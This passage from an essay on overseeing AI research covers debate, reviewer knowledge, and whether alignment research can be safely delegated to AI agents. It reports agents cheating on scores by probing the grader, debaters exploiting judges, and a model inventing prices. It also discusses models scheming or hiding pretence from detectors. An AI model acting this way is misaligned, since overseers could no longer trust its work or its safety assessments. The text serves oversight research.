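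*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19, significantly more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. After a debate, they were right 70.1% of the time. The improvement was largest, at 15.2%, among people who already held mainstream beliefs, who were probably not the ones who most needed correcting.

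Debate has worked best when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Carro and colleagues review earlier experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and judges did better with debate than with a single adviser. Without that advantage, judges have not consistently done better with debate than alone, and in one study from 2026 debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This fits the findings about explanations, because debaters could quote the hidden text, which gave the judge firmer evidence than eloquence.

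Developers want to use debate to train models as well as to advise people. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro and colleagues, 2026), a weak judge sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's position or argument, and the judge's verdict serves as a training reward. The paper cites Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that training with debate produced less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. It also cites Wells and colleagues (2026), whose debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

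Replacing the human judge with a weaker model has given mixed results. After reading Carro and colleagues' debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The advantage of debate may also not last. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a comparison by Engels and colleagues (2025) of four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate gave the overseer the best chance at a given gap in ability, but in all four the overseer did worse as the other system got stronger.

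An output can still contain errors even if a critic finds none. Wen and colleagues also noted in 2024 that most such aids had been tested only on ordinary mistakes, not on the subtle and misleading ones that training on approval encourages.

### Knowledge of the task or of the system

None of these experiments directly compared reviewers taught about the task with reviewers taught about the system, so the comparison here is indirect. For checking a single output, the evidence favours knowledge of the task over knowledge of the system, especially knowledge of the requirements a right answer must meet. People caught more wrong answers with a list of requirements than with a picture of the agent's steps, and seeing the steps often falsely reassured them. The chest radiologists in Lebovitz's study could check the areas an AI tool circled on a scan because they knew what bone looks like, even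 though they did not know how the tool worked.

Reviewers can know what a right answer requires without being able to do the whole task, but they often learn it by doing the work. Bainbridge's point that skills fade with disuse therefore matters even for people who will never have to take over the task. A young lawyer who has only approved AI-drafted contracts may not know which clauses might be missing.

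The most useful thing a reviewer can know about a system is how it tends to fail, because she then knows where to look. A reviewer who knew that Magentic-UI makes up a price when it can't find one would check the prices first. Someone who knew that developers had trained a model on the approval of hurried readers would give less weight to a smooth argument. People can learn both facts from records of past errors, without understanding the model's weights.

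The balance changes when people are deciding whether to use a system at all. Gaube and colleagues accordingly assign radiologists to correct individual patients' reports and developers to watch for a decline in accuracy across thousands of patients.

An employer could test whether reviewers catch more errors when they know the task better or when they know the system's usual mistakes. It could give some reviewers more training in the task and others a list of those mistakes, then count how many planted errors each group catches.

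## Delegating research whose quality is hard to judge

An employer can plant errors for reviewers to find only if somebody knows which answers are right, and for some research nobody does. There may be no certificate to check, and the only trial that would settle the question may be too dangerous to run. Many AI companies face this problem because they plan to have AI systems do much of their alignment research, the work of making AI do what people intend.

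In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, people start with an AI system, Agent 0, and confirm that it is not *scheming* (pursuing a hidden objective). Many copies of Agent 0 then help them study whether the more capable Agent 1 is safe. If the evidence looks good enough, the company uses Agent 1, partly to help study Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than any person. Each round ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. As the agents improve, people do less of the research and eventually read the agents' reports, much as a funding body reads reports from the scientists it pays.

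The plan fails if an agent sabotages the research or if nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe. Bowkis and colleagues ask what else could go wrong when no agent is scheming and the research seems to have succeeded.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether a piece of work meets them. A *fuzzy* task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

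Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. It is hard to define a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis and colleagues put most writing in this group because people can give reliable feedback on it. They think this is why language models write well, and that the models' success at writing is no reason to expect equally good results where people's feedback is unreliable.

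A *hard-to-supervise task* is a fuzzy task on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Asking more physicists would have helped correct random mistakes, but not this one, because most of them shared it.

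Alignment research combines tasks whose results are easy to check with tasks whose results are hard to judge. An agent that searches another model for bad behaviour writes code that a programmer can check, but it also decides which behaviours to look for, how to set up each test, how to read an ambiguous record and what to report. These decisions arise throughout the work, so a company can't simply give agents the easily checked tasks and keep the others for people.

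### How research could mislead without sabotage

The argument that Bowkis and colleagues make has four premises:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable system is safe, so people have to infer it from proxies.
2. The pieces of evidence share errors, and people may not know which ones.
3. Training agents for reviewers' approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss.
4. If people discover a mistake only after deploying the system, it may be too late to correct it.

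If all four are true, a company could review the research carefully and still conclude with confidence that a dangerous system is safe.

To measure safety directly, the company would have to give the system a real opportunity to do serious harm and see what it did. Instead it relies on proxies such as honesty tests, probes on the system's activations, and experiments on weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how far results from the weaker models apply to a stronger one.

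*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of UK AISI's alignment team, describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but might kill them, while a petri dish test is safe but may not predict what the drug does in a body. Researchers making AI more capable have safer ways to test their work. For example, a company can score a trading system on pretend money, then on real money, and survive some bad results. The author worries that agents will therefore speed up this work much more than they speed up alignment research.

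Training for approval makes the remaining errors harder to find, as it did with the language models that learned to mislead hurried readers. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes that reviewers are not used to. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer might not think to check for this, because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it. They conclude only that AI research could contain more undetected errors than equivalent human research, and do not measure the difference.

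Scientists usually recover from bad judgement by trying again. Physicists gave up the aether because they could test its consequences. Bowkis and colleagues note that this works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Trying again could fail completely in alignment if the first clear sign of an error is a catastrophe.

This last premise depends on how suddenly the danger arrives. One commenter on the AISI note pointed out that AI has so far improved continuously, with small gaps between models. If dangerous systems first misbehave in minor, noticeable ways, people can learn from those cases. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write out their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. But they worry that methods that work on these models may stop working on more capable ones, and that nobody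 will know in advance when that will happen.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Suppose there is an even chance that a new system is dangerous. A safe system passes every study. A dangerous one has a 50% chance of passing any particular study, so each study on its own is fairly weak evidence. The system passes all ten. If m is the chance that a dangerous system would do this, then by Bayes' rule

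chance that the system is dangerous = m / (1 + m)

If the studies are independent, m is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the chance of danger is about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume the system can't tell it is being tested, and that there is a 20% chance this assumption is false. If it is false, a dangerous system passes everything. If it is true, a dangerous system passes each study with probability 0.375, independently. The chance of passing any single study is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5, so nobody has misjudged any individual study. But the chance of passing all ten is now

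m = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375¹⁰ ≈ 0.20004

and the chance that the system is dangerous is about 16.7%, or one in six.

| Studies the system has passed | Chance that a dangerous system passes them all | Chance that this system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten that share the assumption | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Twenty that share the assumption | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Ten that share it and one that does not | 10.0% | 9.1% |

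An assessor who treats the ten studies as independent will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 160. Adding ten more studies of the same kind barely changes the risk, while adding one that doesn't need the assumption nearly halves it. Having agents produce research in bulk is therefore a poor way for a company to become confident.

The calculation was easy because the example specified the shared assumption and its probability. In practice, agents with the same weights and training data may share errors that nobody has noticed, and the people who review their work may share them too. Comparing the studies two at a time might not reveal the connection. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads and whether they match, any two of these facts are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

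Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing how their pieces of evidence depend on each other, which helps them account for the connections they have thought of. A company could also have an agent pick out a few decisive papers, so that there is less to combine. It would then have to trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter, which is also hard to supervise.

### The client who wants seven perpendicular lines

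John Wentworth, who doubted that checking is generally easier than finding, reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary business. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert can't convince her that this is impossible. Wentworth expects people who hand alignment research to an AI system to be in the client's position, because they don't understand the problem well enough to know what to ask for.

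Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague uses interpretability tools to look inside the model and correctly reports that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and that they can trust its answer. The tools worked, but the model's answer had nothing to do with whether the plan was good. Wentworth wrote this with an older kind of model in mind. He thinks many people would avoid this mistake, and he expects the mistakes that happen in practice to be subtler.

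Choosing a good expert takes expertise too. Someone who can't program has trouble telling a good programmer from a confident bad one, and a person who trains an AI system has the same trouble deciding which answers to reward. In the cases Wentworth describes, the client also doesn't realise anything has gone wrong, so she never tries to fix it. This is worse than the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which people find the mistake, but too late.

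Better software could prevent some of these errors, just as aircraft designers put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever so that pilots would stop confusing it with the flap lever. But designers can do this only if they know which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth therefore mainly advises anyone who hopes to delegate alignment research to learn more about alignment, and he thinks even partial knowledge helps.

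### Why people can usually delegate expert work

No single person could design all of an iPhone or an airliner, yet the executives who commission them get working products. If ignorance were as much of an obstacle as Wentworth suggests, it is hard to see how anything complicated would get made. A reviewer of Wentworth's post argued that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be no more likely to convince people than someone with a wrong solution, and the reviewer doesn't think that is the case.

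So delegation often works, but mostly because of things other than the client's own judgement. A patient, for example, can't assess a surgeon's technique. She relies on the surgeon's training and licence, colleagues who would notice serious incompetence, a reputation from earlier operations, and finally whether she gets better.

Later results probably matter most, because people can check the other kinds of support against them. Anyone can tell whether a phone makes calls or whether astronauts have come back from the Moon, and a vaccine trial can show people who could never have made the vaccine that it works. A surgeon's reputation is largely a record of such results. No researcher, human or artificial, has a record of making systems safe when they are far more capable than people. An agent's excellent record on tasks that people can grade is useful only if its performance carries over to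 tasks that they can't.

Standards are weaker in alignment than in surgery because the field is young and its experts disagree about which existing work is good. The experts can still check one another, and sometimes that has to be enough. Another commenter on the AISI note gave the example of American army officers who had to trust physicists that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Other physicists could follow the calculation, even though the officers could not. If most of the experts are copies of one AI system, a second opinion from another copy is worth much less, as with the panel of nine AI graders that counted as about two independent votes.

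Wentworth is therefore wrong if he means that people can't delegate work they don't understand. But the usual examples of successful delegation were helped by conditions that alignment research mostly lacks, so they are weak evidence that delegating alignment research would succeed.

### Judging the work and judging its source

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks people have a real chance of building the missing support. He distinguishes *output-focused* evaluation, which examines the work itself, from *process-focused* evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, someone checking the accuracy of a string theory textbook can try to follow its claims, or look into the authors' reputations and how carefully other physicists reviewed it.

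Most judgements combine evidence about the output with evidence about whoever produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent and because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing such a good story. If Bob were far cleverer than the detective, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a manager whose code review catches honest mistakes but not hidden ones can rely on that review only if she has reason to think the programmer isn't hiding anything.

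Carlsmith also sorts research into three kinds by how people can check it. The first aims to improve a number. In the second, which he calls normal science, people can test ideas by experiment or check the mathematics. In the third, conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, they can only think and argue. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science on this definition because it made testable predictions.

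He believes much alignment research is normal science and that agents could take it over fairly soon. People could then use those agents to run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge the conceptual part. For example, they could withhold recent string theory results from an AI system's training and see whether physicists from other fields, working with that system, reach them. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure which aids help people find them.

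To learn whether an agent's ability carries over to work nobody can grade, Carlsmith suggests first testing whether it carries over to harder work that people can grade. For example, if people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that the system's ability also carries over to level 3. That evidence would be much weaker if the system were scheming, because it could do well on level 2 in order to be trusted with level 3.

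Carlsmith doubts that splitting the job into small parts and having AI systems debate the difficult points would enable a large team of ordinary online workers to judge new research in string theory. But he argues that the first aim is only to get research as good as the best human experts produce, which is easier to judge than research far beyond them.

Carlsmith also accepts that combining many experiments into a judgement about risk is partly conceptual work. Hidden correlations cause errors at this step, so he largely agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about where the difficulty is. They differ more on whether a great deal of easier research would make that difficulty manageable.

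### Training on questions that people can grade

Josh Clymer answers Wentworth more directly in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He describes the objection as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that a system trained by people with poor judgement will learn to repeat it. He proposes rewarding the way a system investigates a question instead of the conclusion it reaches. Graders would look at how it changes its view when it finds new evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties.

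Developers would use questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how a change in student loans would affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal. Several systems trained in slightly different ways would then research the question that matters, perhaps whether to deploy a new model, and debate the answer. Developers would have to check that the method works. Clymer suggests withholding everything written after 2020 from the systems and testing whether they can forecast later events and rediscover later research.

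He doesn't require perfect advice, only better conclusions than people would otherwise reach. His proposal depends on the systems not being seriously misaligned at the start, and not becoming so as their work grows more complex. A system that optimized only for approval would also investigate questions well while people were grading it, so good graded work would not show that this condition is met.

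One commenter pointed out that a system might be able to tell original research from problems that people already know how to grade, and could behave differently on each. Developers could try to hide the difference by restricting what the system knows, but this might make it much worse at research.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long criticized such plans. In a comment on Clymer's earlier post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, he asked for the simple principle behind them. He imagined a foundation that runs an essay contest to find out what it is getting wrong about AI, but whose judges always give the prize to someone reassuring. He asked how the foundation could use those verdicts to train a system that would tell it that it was wrong.

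Clymer proposed working in small steps, where a system that faithfully imitated a good researcher for three months could help build and check one that did so for six months, which could then help with a twelve-month one. Another commenter objected that several researchers with three months each often can't do what one does in six, because some thoughts depend on earlier ones. The commenter added that combining safe parts does not always make a safe whole. Clymer replied that the scheme was mainly an illustration. He expects developers to train systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers and then, near the end, on harder ones, where the systems would learn to imitate how careful people improve their views.

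This left the critics asking why good conduct on the checkable tasks should carry over to the others. A system might only be pretending to behave well, and training it not to show signs of pretence might teach it to hide them. Clymer suggests training against one detector and using a different one to check whether the pretence has gone. That is a reasonable experiment, but it fails if the system learns to evade both detectors, because the developers would see the same clean result as if the pretence had gone.

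### What experiments found in 2026

By 2026 AI agents could do alignment research well when it had a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It is a small-scale version of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

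share recovered = (new − weak) / (best − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "best" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the true answers, and "new" is its accuracy after training with the new method. If these were 60%, 80% and 75%, the method would have recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days.

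The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they would change a single answer, submit the whole set again and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

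Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For all ten, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. In the seven categories where human researchers had offered ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which produced a method reported in the paper.

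These are impressive results for research that people can score, and they support Carlsmith's view that agents can take over much of the normal science. They don't show whether the agents would do good research without a score, as Chen and colleagues themselves point out, citing Bowkis and colleagues. The agents' repairs to the small models carried over to new tests, but this doesn't show how good the agents' own judgement is.

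Other experiments asked whether training a model to behave well in one setting makes it behave well in another. The results were mixed:

- Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but it did not improve the results of separate audits.
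- OpenAI found that rewarding a model for beneficial traits improved seemingly unrelated behaviour. The improvement lasted when people used hostile prompts or further training to push the model towards harm.
- In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained models on documents about AI behaving well or badly. The choice of documents mattered in situations close to the training material. In ordinary chats the two kinds had similar effects, and on tasks where the model acted as an agent neither made a measurable difference.

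Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The hacking exercises in which Claude Mythos 5 gave good answers about an attack and then carried it out are another reason for caution. Good conduct evidently can carry over to new situations, but whether it does depends on the kind of training and how different the situation is. In each of these cases, people found out whether it had carried over by grading what the model did in the new situation, which they can't reliably do for a hard-to-supervise task.

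### What each side would have to show

Supporters of delegation would have to show that agents do well on fuzzy research when the people running the test know the answer but the agents and their supervisors don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such tasks. The first is work that is hard for a layperson to judge but easy for an expert, so experts can mark the result to measure how well laypeople supervise an agent. The second is research projects that finished after the agent's training data ends.

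The results would be more convincing if they held up as the gap between training and test grew, and if the agents couldn't tell which work people would grade. Supporters would also have to show that agents can properly combine pieces of evidence that share errors. One test is whether agents that forecast groups of related events give realistic odds of several forecasts failing together. Even then, supporters would be extrapolating from work that some expert can judge to work that no expert can.

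Critics have to show more than the possibility of undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. If errors serious enough to reverse a safety assessment regularly went undetected, that would be strong evidence against relying on such reviews. If the reviewers caught nearly all of them, critics would need a reason to expect accidental errors to be harder to find than deliberate ones.

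The critics also need to compare agents with human researchers, who would have to use the same proxies, combine the same correlated evidence and decide without a safe trial. If agents make more of the errors that reviewers miss, a company has a reason to have people do the research. If people working alone would miss just as many errors, excluding agents would not make the assessment trustworthy, and the argument would count against building the next system at all until somebody finds a better way to judge it.
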